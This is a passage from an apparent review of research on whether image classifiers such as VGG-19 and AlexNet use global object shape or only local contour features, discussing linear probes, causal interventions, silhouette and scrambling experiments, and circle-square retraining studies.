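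The title of *Refit the Probe* states that removing a single direction is not a test of necessity. In *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), ordinary least-squares probes decoded their target from a small transformer, but changing the activations along the probes' directions didn't change the output as it should have. Probes with a penalty on large weights mostly passed this test, provided the researchers chose the penalty's strength by how these changes affected the network's output. The weights of a successful shape probe may therefore be a bad guide to where the network keeps the shape information it uses.

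### Decodable and used information in vision models

The clearest demonstration in an image network is *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025). Huang and Chang trained a vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles on a grid. A transformer keeps a list of activations for each image patch and another, the CLS token, from which it computes its answer. They took activations from one image and inserted them into the network while it processed an image with a different number of objects. If the answer moves towards the first image's count, the inserted activations affect the output.

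In the final layers, a probe could read the count from a patch containing an object more than 90% of the time, but replacing that patch's activations had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse, yet replacing the activations could change the answer. A probe could also read the count from the CLS token by the middle layers, well before the layers where replacing that token's activations affected the answer.

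Part of this result follows from the network's design, because after the last attention step nothing in an object patch can reach the answer, however easy it is to decode. The result for the middle layers is more surprising, though the inserted activations often moved the count only part of the way. The task is also artificial, with only 1,000 images. Still, the result shows that a probe can do best where the information no longer affects the answer and poorly where it does.

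Location complicates removal as well. Wang and Lu ran ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on pairs of images with and without a cue, such as a background that usually goes with a class. At each layer, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the image without it. They then calculated what share of the cue's effect on the class score this had undone:

share undone = (original score − score after replacement) / (original score − score without the cue)

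In early layers, the replacement undid most of the effect. In 86% to 93% of the pairs, it undid little beyond a certain depth, typically around 60% of the way through the network. The cue still affected the output, but its influence had spread to other locations. An experimenter who erased an object's outline from the late feature maps only at its original location might therefore wrongly conclude that the network didn't need the outline.

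A network can use the information that a probe decodes. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) examines networks that control robots from camera images and instructions. Linear probes predicted the robot's movements almost perfectly, and removing the probes' directions made the robot fail. In one of these models, removing features that tracked the objects and concepts in the task left the success rate at 93%, while removing features chosen for their link to movement lowered it by 14 points. In a language model, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found only a weak overlap between the features that a probe weighted most and those the output was most sensitive to.

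None of these experiments concerns shape in an ImageNet classifier, but *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024) comes closer. Fel, Béthune and colleagues extracted 10,000 features, each a direction in activation space, from the last layer before the output of a ResNet-50. They then used linear probes to find how early in the network each feature became decodable, and counted those that became decodable only in late layers as complex. Simple features often responded to colours or lines, and complex ones to object parts, ears or curves. The complex features tended to matter less for the network's decisions. This is consistent with a network that has shape information but gives it little weight, although the link between complexity and shape rests on visual inspection of 30 groups of features, and ears and curves are local shapes.

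### Strong signals and important signals

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested whether a network devotes most of its activations to what matters most. They trained a small network to compute two equally important features, each with its own output. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. After training, the network got both right every time on new data.

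*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which discusses the results for neuroscientists, reports that the easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one about 5%. Learning the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The 2024 paper also confirmed that both signals affected the network's answers. Shifting the activations along either signal flipped the answer for that feature and left the other answer unchanged, unless the shift was very large. The hard feature needed a smaller shift because its signal was weaker.

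A serious problem with comparing whole patterns of activation is that the strongest signal may not be the most important to the output. In a supervised ResNet-50, the cue-conflict images with the most similar activations usually shared a texture and seldom a shape. Texture therefore had the stronger signal, but the output could still depend just as much on shape.

Probes are less affected by this problem. In this small network, an ideal linear probe would read both features perfectly, since the network's output layer does. But a probe trained on only a few hundred noisy examples may miss a weak signal that the output depends on, or do very well on a strong signal that doesn't affect the output. Probe accuracy can therefore understate or overstate a feature's importance to the output.

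Networks don't always represent simple features most strongly. Among networks trained to classify an object's colour, texture and shape together, plain convolutional networks represented colour most strongly, while ResNets represented shape most strongly, even though shape took longest to learn. With three objects per image and fewer possible answers, both kinds of network represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. The strength of the shape signal thus depends on aspects of the architecture and task that have little to do with how much the output relies on shape.

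A failed probe proves even less, because a network may use information that a simple probe can't read. *Representation biases* gives the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, in which every step computes with encrypted data without decrypting it. Ordinary networks are unlikely to make information that hard to read.

### What a demonstration for shape would need

A convincing experiment would test the probe only on images made from object photographs that were not used to train it. It would also report the same probe's accuracy when each photograph is given a random label and when the network is replaced with an untrained copy. Size, position and texture would vary independently of the class. To support a claim about global shape, the experiment would also need some classes that share the same contour fragments and differ only in how the fragments fit together.

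The experimenter would then have to change the shape information and observe the network's own output. For example, they could use images of a knife and a bottle that both have elephant skin, and replace the shape component of the knife's activations with the bottle's. If the network depends on that component, the score for "bottle" should rise and the score for "knife" should fall, even if the network still labels the image "elephant". The scores should change much as they do when the bottle replaces the knife in the image itself. Replacing a random component of the same size should change them much less, and a texture probe should work as well after the shape component is replaced as it did before.

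A separate test is needed to show whether the network relies on shape when it classifies ordinary photographs. The experimenter would remove the shape component from the network's representation, train a fresh probe to check that it is gone, and measure how much accuracy the classifier loses. A large loss, with texture information intact, would be strong evidence that the network relies on shape. If accuracy stayed the same, the network might still be using shape information that neither probe could detect.

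## Local contour features and global shape in silhouettes

A linear probe may identify a knife from fragments of its contour alone, and a network's final layer could do the same. To test this, experimenters have to change the fragments and their arrangement separately. Silhouettes and outlines suit this purpose because they contain little besides contour.

### Attneave's cat

The distinction between fragments and arrangement goes back to a drawing in *Some Informational Aspects of Visual Perception* (Attneave, 1954). Attneave took the contours of a sleeping cat, marked the 38 points where they curve most sharply, and joined those points with straight lines. The result still looks like a sleeping cat. Attneave points out that its content consists of the positions of the points and which ones are connected.

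An object's local contour features are the forms of the short stretches that make up its contour, whether straight, curved to some degree, or bent at some angle, regardless of where those stretches are. Its global shape is the position of the stretches relative to one another, regardless of the object's size or location in the image. Attneave's cat has few of a real cat's local contour features, since straight lines and corners have replaced the curves, but it has almost all of the global shape, because the 38 points haven't moved. If someone cut up a silhouette of a cat and reassembled the pieces at random, the result would keep almost all of the local contour features but little of the global shape.

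Global shape depends on how the elements of a contour are arranged, not on what those elements are. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* (Baker, Garrigan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a square made of small green dots, which would still be a square if any other marks replaced the dots in the same arrangement.

There is no agreed length at which a stretch of contour stops being local. One way to treat the difference as a matter of degree is to let a point travel once around the outline as t goes from 0 to 1, and to write its position as a sum of circular motions:

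x(t) + i·y(t) = Σₖ cₖ · exp(2πikt)

Terms with k near zero describe slow changes along the contour, which give the outline its overall form, such as how elongated it is. Terms with k far from zero add fine detail. Baker, Wilder and Elder (2024) use this description in *Differential sensitivity of humans and deep networks to the amplitude and phase* and report that people are much more sensitive to the low frequencies than ImageNet-trained networks are.

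The cat is a demonstration rather than an experiment. As Kurbat (1993) points out in *The Role of Curvature in Representing Shapes for Recognition*, Attneave had no control condition, and a later cat drawn through the points midway between the sharpest curves looked just as recognisable. When people saw the drawings for only 100 milliseconds, they were slower and made more errors on both straightened cats than on a normal line drawing. In Kurbat's own experiment, people saw each drawing for 200 milliseconds and answered a yes-or-no question about the object's name. For smoothly curved objects, they were right 92.0% of the time when the lines joined the sharpest points and 87.8% when the lines joined the points in between. For angular objects such as an arrow, the figures were 96.8% and 47.9%, the second of which is about chance. Lines between the midpoints of an arrow's edges cut off its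 corners, so they change the overall form as well as the details. People can evidently still recognise objects after a lot of local change, though more slowly and less accurately, provided that the overall arrangement survives.

### Early evidence for human-like shape sensitivity

*Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016) reported the most encouraging early results. It tested CaffeNet, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet on drawings of 61 everyday objects. The networks named 80% to 90% of the colour drawings correctly. Accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower for greyscale versions and another 30 points lower for solid black silhouettes, at around 40%, but this was still well above the chance rate of less than 2%.

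People also did considerably worse on the silhouettes than on the colour drawings, and the networks remained about 20% behind them. This comparison is rough because the networks chose among 61 labels, while people saw each picture for 100 milliseconds and chose among 657 names, including synonyms and general terms such as "bird". Silhouettes that were hard for people also tended to be hard for the networks. Some of the networks' wrong answers named objects with a similar shape, such as "grasshopper" for a bee, but others did not, such as "whistle" for a lion.

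Kubilius and colleagues also found that networks grouped unfamiliar shapes much as people do. One set had nine invented objects that combined three proportions (tall, square or wide) with three styles (spiky, smooth or blocky). People judged objects of the same style to be similar, whatever their proportions, and the networks' outputs showed the same grouping. Kubilius and colleagues call the style "perceived shape" and the proportions "physical form". But spikes and smooth curves are local contour features, whereas proportions are a property of the whole object, so local features alone could have been enough to produce this grouping.

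Another test used simple solids called geons, each with two variants that differed from it by about the same amount in pixels. One variant changed a property that persists from nearly every viewpoint, such as whether an edge is straight or curved, and the other changed only a measurement. People find the first kind of change more noticeable. The networks' activations also usually changed more for the first kind, and in some layers this held for all 22 sets of geons. The networks' mistakes tended to involve the curvature of the solid's main axis, which people notice readily. These results are good evidence that ImageNet training makes networks sensitive to contour, but they don't establish whether that sensitivity extends beyond fragments of contour.

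### Retextured silhouettes

Baker and colleagues began their five experiments with 40 silhouettes, half of animals and half of artifacts (manufactured objects). They filled each one with the texture of a different object, for example a teapot with the surface of a golf ball. They then compared the probabilities that VGG-19 gave to the two classes. The texture's class had the higher probability on 23 images and the shape's class on 17, but artifacts and animals gave very different results:

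| | 20 artifacts | 20 animals |
|---|---|---|
| Shape more probable than texture | 14 | 3 |
| Shape among the five most probable classes | 7 | 1 |
| Average probability of the shape's class | 17.90% | 1.75% |
| Average probability of the texture's class | 3.22% | 3.73% |

The texture's class got about the same average probability in both groups, so the difference comes from shape. For artifacts, VGG-19 mostly favoured shape over texture, although standard ImageNet networks are usually considered texture-biased. Geirhos and colleagues' filled silhouettes had also produced a weaker texture bias than their style-transfer images.

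Many of these comparisons were between two classes with very low probabilities. For an airplane covered in otter fur, VGG-19 gave "airplane" a probability of two in a million, and its top three classes were hatchet, nail and hook. Across the 40 images, the network's first choice matched the shape on five, the texture on four and neither on 31. The usual formula would give it a shape bias of 5 / (5 + 4), or 56%, based on only nine images.

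### Glass figurines, outlines and black silhouettes

The next three experiments removed the conflicting texture. Baker and colleagues used photographs of 20 glass figurines, 40 outline drawings, and the 40 silhouettes from the first experiment in solid black. They counted an answer as correct if the right label was among a network's five most probable classes:

| Images | VGG-19 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
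| Glass figurines | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Outlines | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Black silhouettes | 20 of 40 | 15 of 40 |

Neither network ranked the right label first for any figurine or outline, though people named all of them easily. VGG-19's two successes with glass figurines were a great white shark, whose label it ranked fourth, and a grand piano, whose label it ranked second, behind "radio telescope". When the researchers tried five more glass pianos, it failed on all of them. Many of its errors were kitchen objects such as "water jug", which suggests that it was responding to the glass surface. For the outlines, "envelope" was among the top five classes 19 times, probably because envelopes are also white with thin dark lines.

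These failures don't prove that the outlines had no effect. Baker and colleagues also compared the correct label's probability with the average for the other animals, or the other artifacts, in the set. For the outlines, the correct label was above this average 22 times out of 40. They treat half as the chance rate, but this can be too high, because one very large probability can raise the average above nearly all the other labels. A label picked at random would then exceed the average much less than half the time, so the 22 successes could reflect weak sensitivity to shape.

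VGG-19 did far better on black silhouettes, ranking the correct label first for 12 of the 40 images and in its top five for another eight. All the images had the same colours, so only the contours could have led to different answers. The result is also compatible with the 40% that Kubilius and colleagues found, given that VGG-19 now had 1,000 possible labels.

Colour still mattered a great deal. VGG-19 correctly identified 20 of the black silhouettes, but only seven when the figures were white on black and nine when they were red on white. Colouring a cannon red brought "fire engine" into the network's top five answers. When the researchers drew the same silhouettes as outlines, it remained correct on only three. All of these changes leave the contour in the same position and the object easy for people to recognise. Black may work best because ImageNet has some photographs of objects against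 a bright light. A silhouette also has no contours inside it, which would help a network that treats an object's boundary like any other edge.

### The local contour feature hypothesis

Some errors on the silhouettes suggested to Baker and colleagues what the networks were using. One silhouette was a black bear with mostly straight lines between the main points of its outline, much like Attneave's cat. VGG-19 gave "black bear" a probability of 0.03%, and its top five included "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch", which, unlike real bears, have straight edges.

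They proposed the local contour feature hypothesis, which holds that networks use short stretches of contour and the relations between neighbouring edges, but not the arrangement of the whole shape. These local features can be quite complex. The claw of a hammer, for example, consists of a few edge orientations close together in a particular relation, and a network could detect it without detecting that it is at the end of a handle.

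The hypothesis could explain the gap between artifacts and animals, which also appeared with the black silhouettes, where VGG-19 recognised 13 of the 20 artifacts and seven of the 20 animals. Artifacts often have a part that few other objects share, such as the claw of a hammer or the long thin tubes of a trombone. Most animals have similar legs, backs and heads, and differ more in proportions such as the length of the neck relative to the body. A network limited to fragments should therefore recognise more artifacts. There are exceptions in both groups. For example, a ram's horn or a flamingo's legs might be enough to identify the animal.

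Baker and colleagues mention two other possible explanations. Artifacts such as sofas come in many colours and patterns, so training may give their texture less weight and their shape more. Animals bend and change pose, so training may give their outlines less weight. Either explanation would also lead to better results on artifact silhouettes than on animal silhouettes, so the gap fits the local contour feature hypothesis but does not favour it over these alternatives.

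The errors are ambiguous too. VGG-19 confused an electric guitar with a shovel, a hatchet and an assault rifle, which Baker and colleagues attribute to local curvature. But a guitar and a shovel also have similar global shapes, with a long thin shaft and a broad part at one end. The glass shark's confusion with a warplane could likewise come from the shape of its fins or from how they stick out from a long body. To separate these explanations, the researchers needed to change the fragments and their arrangement independently.

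### Scrambled parts and sawtooth edges

The fifth experiment used silhouettes of a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. VGG-19 ranked the correct label in its top five for all six. In one version of each silhouette, Baker and colleagues moved the object's parts around, which destroyed the global shape but kept most of the local edges. In the other, they left the parts in place and gave the whole contour a sawtooth edge.

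Ten people saw the scrambled silhouettes and ten others saw the sawtooth ones, mixed with 24 intact silhouettes of other objects. They wrote down what each picture showed, first after a one-second view and then, in a second run, with unlimited time:

| Silhouettes | VGG-19, label in top five | People, one second | People, unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts scrambled | 5 of 6 | 28% | 37% |
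| Sawtooth edges | 0 of 6 | 92% | 97% |

(The paper's text gives 23% for scrambled objects at one second, but its abstract has 28%, which is also the average of its figures for the six objects.)

VGG-19 missed only the shirt among the scrambled objects, and its top five labels for the shirt included "sweatshirt". On the sawtooth objects, the correct label ranked 96th on average, and the top classes often included poodles, curly-coated retrievers and Scotch terriers, apparently because the jagged edge resembled curly fur.

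The probabilities are more detailed than the top-five counts. The correct label's average probability was 2.26 times higher for intact silhouettes than for scrambled ones, and 58.73 times higher than for sawtooth ones. In a softmax, the logarithm of a class's probability is its score minus a term that is the same for every class. Dividing a probability by 2.26 therefore lowers the score relative to that term by about 0.8 (ln 2.26), and dividing it by 58.73 lowers it by about 4.1. By this rough measure, scrambling reduced the relative score about a fifth as much as the sawtooth edge did. The measure is rough because it uses averages over only six images, and the silhouettes with the highest probabilities dominate those averages.

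People showed the reverse pattern. They could name nearly every object with a jagged edge but few of the scrambled ones, even with unlimited time. The experiment is strong evidence that VGG-19 and people recognise silhouettes differently.

### "No access" or "not needed here"

The title of Baker and colleagues' paper states that networks "do not classify based on global object shape". They go further in the abstract, where they write that networks have "no access" to global shape, and in the conclusion, where they suggest that networks don't represent it at all. Their experiments support the claim in the title much better than the other two.

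The choice of objects favours local features. Baker and colleagues used only silhouettes that VGG-19 classified correctly. Five of the six were artifacts, which they hypothesize often have a distinctive part, and the sixth was a camel, whose hump is also distinctive. If a violin's curves are enough to identify it, the network can classify it without using the arrangement of its parts, whether or not it has that information. A harder test would use animals that differ mainly in their proportions.

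Six images are also very few. Even if they had been a random sample of the silhouettes that VGG-19 recognises, five successes out of six would be compatible with a true success rate from 36% to nearly 100%. Later work also supports the finding, however. *MindSet* (2024), a collection of psychological tests for networks, describes a later experiment in which networks again did about as well on rearranged silhouettes as on whole ones. *Towards Holistic Vision in Deep Neural Networks* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2025) reports that current networks still have trouble integrating parts into wholes.

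The top-five criterion understates the effect of scrambling, because a label that drops from first place to fifth still counts as correct. The average probability more than halved. People had to give a single name, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the network's. They could also reject the object. Every participant remarked that the scrambled objects weren't real examples of their class, and one described the violin as pieces of a broken guitar. A network with 1,000 object classes has no label for a broken guitar. It might give "violin" the highest score as the nearest available class, even if its activations distinguish the scrambled violin from an intact one.

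The lower probability after scrambling isn't clear evidence for the use of global shape either. Moving the parts also changes the contour where they join, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that scrambling disrupted some local features. The experiment doesn't show how much of the 2.26-fold drop came from the new joins and how much from the new arrangement.

The sawtooth result has a different problem, because a jagged edge both removes the original local features and adds new ones that point to other classes. Suppose a classifier sums two signals, a global one worth +1 when the arrangement fits the correct class and a local one worth +3 when the fragments fit, and gives the correct label if the sum is positive. An intact silhouette scores 4. Scrambling might reduce the global signal to −1, but the sum is then 2 and the label is still correct. If the sawtooth edge changes the local signal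 to −3, the sum is −2 and the label is wrong. If the edge only removed the local signal, the sum would be 1 and the label would be correct.

This classifier would produce the same pattern as VGG-19 even though it uses global shape. VGG-19's answers included poodles and terriers, which suggests that the jagged edges misled it and didn't just remove local evidence. The experiment therefore has the latency problem that Baker and colleagues themselves described, with local contour in place of texture.

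All five experiments also used only the networks' outputs, so they can't establish what the activations represent. Other work gives some reason to expect that activations contain information about arrangement. Hermann and Lampinen's probes could decode the large letter in a Navon figure, which is formed only by the arrangement of the small letters, from an untrained AlexNet. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) reports that one part of a Swin transformer's activation space could be used to match silhouettes to edge maps of the same photographs. This requires contour information that stays the same when a solid figure is reduced to lines, although that information could still be local.

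### Scrambling features inside a network

Whether networks use the arrangement of parts when they need it is a separate question. In *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022) tested this more directly by scrambling a network's feature maps instead of its images, because cutting up an image creates artificial edges and damages the parts.

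They first trained a base network whose units had small receptive fields, as small as 11 pixels wide, and froze it. They then fed its feature maps into a second network, which could combine features from across the whole image. After training the second network, they moved the features to random positions and measured how much its accuracy fell. Each feature still described the same part of the object, but its position no longer showed where that part was.

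The loss in accuracy was largest for networks trained on human-drawn sketches, which have no texture, and smallest for those trained on a set of animal photographs, with ImageNet in between. Moving features only to neighbouring positions reduced accuracy much less, so the loss came mainly from disrupting relations between distant features.

Scrambling affected some ImageNet classes far more than others. Farahat and colleagues divided each class's F1 score after scrambling by its score before scrambling. The F1 score penalises both missed objects and false alarms. With the 11-pixel base network, the ratio ranged from 0.05 to 0.91 across the classes that the model had classified reliably. Classes with a characteristic surface, such as zebra, brain coral and rapeseed, lost little. Water tower, electric locomotive and horse cart were among those that lost the most.

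A control experiment makes it less likely that these losses occurred only because scrambled input was unfamiliar. The researchers trained other copies of the second network on features in one fixed scrambled order, so the order was familiar. On sketches, with the smallest base receptive fields, these copies improved on the base network less than the copies trained on the correct order did. On ImageNet and the animal photographs, they didn't improve on it at all. The correct spatial arrangement therefore helped the networks learn.

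These results contradict the idea that convolutional networks ignore how features fit together, but they are easier to reconcile with the claim that networks don't use global shape. Even on sketches, enlarging the base network's receptive field beyond 47 pixels brought little benefit, and a square of that size covers only 4% to 5% of the image. Farahat and colleagues conclude that networks combine features into parts of intermediate size, and they found no evidence that networks capture the shape of a whole object. A part of that size could include a hammer's claw and the start of its handle, but usually not the entire hammer.

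VGG-19 could identify most of the six silhouettes from their fragments, so it is more accurate to say that it didn't need global shape for them than that it had no access to it. A network that uses arrangement to identify a locomotive does not necessarily use it for a violin. Standard ImageNet training may still never produce a usable representation of a complete outline. Baker and colleagues suggest that the other cues in photographs may be too helpful for one to develop. They suspected that even training designed to reward global shape wouldn't be enough, but they didn't test this.

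## Circles, squares and whether networks can learn global shape

If a network trained on ImageNet doesn't use global shape, its architecture may be unable to learn it, or ImageNet may never have required it. In *Local features and global shape information in object classification*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2020) tried to distinguish between these explanations by retraining ImageNet networks to tell circles from squares.

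They retrained AlexNet in two ways. In restricted retraining, they replaced its final layer with two output units and trained only the weights leading into them. The other layers stayed frozen, so the network had to make do with features it had already learned from ImageNet. In unrestricted retraining, every weight could change, so the network could develop new features if the task called for them. (It still started from its ImageNet weights, so this isn't a test of everything the architecture could learn.)

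### Squares made of curves

The training set consisted of 16,000 white outlines of circles and squares in many sizes and positions, with a fifth held back for validation. AlexNet's error on the validation images was 1.7% after restricted retraining and 1.0% after unrestricted retraining. A VGG-19 with only its last layer retrained had an error of 2.3%.

A network could tell circles from squares by their overall form, or by whether short stretches of line are curved or straight. Baker and colleagues therefore drew eight test figures in which these cues conflicted. Four were squares with sides made of half-circles, and four were circles with outlines made of right-angled corners.

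AlexNet labeled all four squares "circle" and the two large circles "square". It labeled only the two small circles correctly, perhaps because their corners were too small for the network to detect as such. Its labels were the same after both kinds of retraining, and VGG-19 gave the same labels. Even when all its weights could change, AlexNet still classified mostly by the local elements, which had been enough to solve the training task.

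Baker and colleagues also compared AlexNet's activations for pairs of figures. In the second layer, the most similar pair was a plain circle and a circle made of corners, which could mean that overall form affects the early layers but has little influence later. In most of the deeper layers, however, the most similar pair was the circle made of corners and the square made of curves, which share neither their elements nor their overall form. In another comparison, activations were most similar for figures of similar size. These correlations therefore provide little evidence about whether the network represents global shape.

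Baker and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized ImageNet and ImageNet together, then on ImageNet alone. After unrestricted retraining, it classified nearly everything except squares, rectangles and right triangles as a circle. They describe it as a network trained to have a shape bias, and conclude that such training doesn't produce sensitivity to global shape. But Islam and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained this way is hardly more shape-biased than a standard one. A purely local strategy doesn't explain the network's answers either, since it classified a rhombus, which has straight edges and corners, as a circle.

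### Making the local elements uninformative

In the second experiment, Baker and colleagues changed the training images so that the kind of element no longer indicated whether the shape was a circle or a square. They made 1,369 circles and 1,369 squares from each of four kinds of element (straight edges, squiggles, clouds and stars). AlexNet reached 99.95% accuracy on the validation images with restricted retraining and 100% with unrestricted retraining.

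Both networks then classified more of the original test figures by their overall shape:

| Answers that matched the overall shape | AlexNet, plain outlines | AlexNet, varied elements | VGG-19, plain outlines | VGG-19, varied elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four circles made of corners | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Four squares made of curves | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

AlexNet again performed almost identically whether Baker and colleagues retrained only its final layer or all of its layers. The features it had learned from ImageNet therefore already contained the information it used to give the new answers.

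### Random lines, fragments and larger corners

The third experiment tested whether AlexNet had really begun to use global shape. It used the network whose layers had all been retrained in the second experiment, without training it further.

For the first test, Baker and colleagues placed short straight lines along an invisible circle or square and turned each line at random. The positions of the lines still traced the shape, but their directions didn't. AlexNet labelled 1,350 of the 1,369 circles correctly, but only 59 of the 1,369 squares. (That is 51.5% correct overall, or about chance. The paper gives 59.3%, apparently because it divides by 2,378 images instead of 2,738.)

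This failure supports the view that AlexNet relied on another local cue. In the training figures, neighbouring elements on a circle differed in direction by 12 to 60 degrees, while those on a square differed by 0 or 90 degrees. A network could therefore solve the task by comparing neighbours, without using the shape of the whole figure. Randomly oriented lines seldom differ by exactly 0 or 90 degrees, so a network that followed this rule would classify nearly everything as a circle, as AlexNet did.

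A network can classify nearly every figure as a circle and still distinguish circles from squares internally. AlexNet classified 98.6% of the circles and 95.7% of the squares as circles, and with so many images the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the network's scores for the two shapes follow bell curves of the same width, their averages are about half a standard deviation apart. Some information about shape may therefore remain in the network, and training a new final layer on these figures would show how much. Random lines are also unlike anything in the training set, and Baker and colleagues note that they can distort the overall shape of small figures.

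The second test broke four figures into disconnected pieces. These were the two circles and two squares that AlexNet had classified by their elements in the first experiment and by their overall shape in the second. AlexNet gave the same answers as before, each with a probability of at least 96%. Baker and colleagues infer that the network had learned to detect larger fragments. A filter that covers several corners can blur them into a single curve, and that curve remains when the rest of the circle is gone.

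A network that used both large fragments and their arrangement might give the same answers, since it could only choose between "circle" and "square". To address this objection, Baker and colleagues compared the scores before the softmax, which don't have to add up to one. They found no reliable difference between whole and broken figures, but with only four figures they could have detected only a large difference.

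If AlexNet was blurring small corners into curves, larger corners should be harder to blur. Baker and colleagues tested this with a new circle made of fewer, larger corners, and AlexNet classified it as a square with a probability of 84.6%. This fits their explanation well, but it is only one image, and its cues conflict. The result shows that large corners can outweigh a circular arrangement, but the network might still register that arrangement.

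Given the three tests, larger fragments are the most plausible explanation of AlexNet's improvement. Farahat and colleagues suggest that networks might learn such features because those of intermediate size may be the most useful. A very small feature occurs in too many classes, while a very complex one is missing from many examples of its own class.

The evidence is weaker for Baker and colleagues' broader conclusion that global configuration plays no role in these networks' object recognition, even when the training data favour it. Their training images did not require global shape, because differences in direction between neighbouring elements were enough to tell the categories apart. Baker and colleagues suspect that feedforward networks will not become sensitive to spatial relations when trained on any categories that a local contour cue can separate. That may be true, but their results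 don't show that the networks are unable to learn global shape when local cues are not enough.

### Last-layer retraining as a linear probe

Restricted retraining amounts to training a linear probe on the 4,096 activations in AlexNet's second-last layer. *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure* (2019) makes a similar point about an earlier experiment in which Baker's group retrained a network to classify squares as fat or thin. It argues that the additional training extracts information available in the original model, and that the group's claim that networks don't perceive illusory contours is too strong.

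Hermann and colleagues used linear probes to recover object shape from cue-conflict images, while Baker and colleagues' probe seems to detect only fragments of the shape. These results are compatible because Hermann and colleagues' probes only had to identify the object that supplied the shape, and fragments may be enough for that.

The results also come from different layers. Hermann and colleagues got their best AlexNet result from the last convolutional layer, whereas Baker and colleagues used a fully connected layer near the output, where shape is harder to decode.

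Another difference is that cue-conflict training penalises a probe for following texture, while the first circle-square experiment did not penalise a probe for following local elements, because they always agreed with the overall shape. Suppose the frozen layer contains a local signal of strength 3 and a global signal of strength 1, both positive for circles and negative for squares. If the probe's weights start at zero, training increases them in proportion to the signals, giving a ratio of 3 to 1. The local signal then contributes 3 × 3 = 9 for every 1 × 1 = 1 from the global signal. A square made of curves scores 9 − 1 = 8 in favour of "circle", even though the global signal correctly indicates "square".

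The second experiment used the same frozen features but different training images, and its probe classified six of the eight figures by their overall shape instead of two. The local answers in the first experiment were therefore poor evidence about what the activations contained. Baker and colleagues designed the third experiment to determine what the new probe had found, but they ran it only on the network with all its layers retrained. Its conclusions extend to the frozen ImageNet features only because the two networks had behaved so similarly before.

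### Closed and open contours

Telling a closed contour from an open one seems to require following the whole line. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) expected this to be hard for networks. Each of their images contained an open or closed main contour, made of three to nine straight segments, and several shorter open lines.

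A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on these images reached 99.95% accuracy. People were right 88.4% of the time when asked which of two images contained the closed contour. Without further training, the network also did well on many variations, including images with curved contours, more segments or no surrounding lines. But its accuracy fell to around chance when the lines changed colour or thickness, changes that people would hardly notice.

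Funke and colleagues then trained BagNet-33, which sees only patches 33 pixels wide, and it still got close to 90%. The task allowed this because every segment in the surrounding lines was at least 32 pixels long, so the end of a shorter segment usually meant that the main contour was open. A patch could contain this clue without showing where the rest of the contour went.

ResNet-50 probably didn't depend on the same clue as BagNet-33. When Funke and colleagues used surrounding lines with shorter segments, BagNet-33 failed and ResNet-50 still did well. So the experiment doesn't show that ResNet-50 used only local features, but the network's near-perfect accuracy doesn't show that it learned what a closed contour is either. Its failures with new colours are also ambiguous, because a network can represent closure but detect only lines that look like those in its training set. AlexNet's failure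 on randomly turned lines is ambiguous for the same reason.

### A simplified visual world

Jarvers and Neumann (2024), in *Teaching deep networks to see shape*, trained networks from random weights on images containing one simple object. In some datasets the network had to distinguish horizontal from vertical rectangles, and in others an L from a T. Colour or stripe direction also predicted the class perfectly. For example, horizontal rectangles were red or blue, and vertical ones were green or magenta.

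All four standard networks learned colour or stripes and practically ignored shape. They scored about 50%, or chance, on grey objects that differed only in shape, and close to 0% when the colours or stripes pointed to the wrong class. Jarvers and Neumann then trained new copies on the grey objects alone, where shape was the only cue:

| Network | Rectangles | L or T |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 98.2% | 84% |
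| ResNet-50 | 75.5% | Failed to learn |
| ViT-B-16, a vision transformer | 50% | 50% |
| Swin-T, a transformer that uses local windows | 50% | 50% |

VGG-19's preference for colour was therefore not due to an inability to learn these shapes. Transformers that had first trained on ImageNet learned both tasks with only their last layer retrained, because ImageNet had given them useful features that the transformers trained only on the grey objects didn't acquire. So an architecture's failure to learn from one dataset, even with every weight free to change, is weak evidence about what it can learn.

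Jarvers and Neumann trace the preference for colour and texture to the way training averages weight changes over many images. For each pair of images x and x′, they measured how similarly the two would change the network's weights:

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Here ∇f(x) is the direction in which the weights must change to raise the output f for image x. Images with similar gradients often belonged to the same class in a small convolutional network that had learned colour or stripes, but seldom did in one that had learned shape. Weight changes towards colour or stripes would therefore add up, while those towards shape would partly cancel. Jarvers and Neumann suggest that networks learn local shape features more readily than global ones for the same reason, but they didn't test this.

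Jarvers and Neumann's tasks barely test whether a network can learn how parts are arranged. An L and a T differ in how their bars join, which is a local feature. Whether a rectangle is horizontal or vertical depends on its overall proportions, but a network can classify it by comparing the total amounts of horizontal and vertical edge, wherever the edges are. Jarvers and Neumann acknowledge that their global feature doesn't require detecting how several parts fit together.

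Baker and colleagues proposed that networks might need recurrent connections, which feed activations back into the network, to perceive global shape. Adding such connections made little difference in Jarvers and Neumann's experiments. *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration* (Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez, 2025) showed that ordinary feedforward networks can learn to link separate edges into a contour much as people do. The networks needed fine-tuning on contour detection, particularly for gentle curves, and receptive fields that grow from layer to layer. But linking edges into a contour is only part of representing a shape, since a network might follow a contour without representing how its distant parts relate.

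### Fragmented outlines

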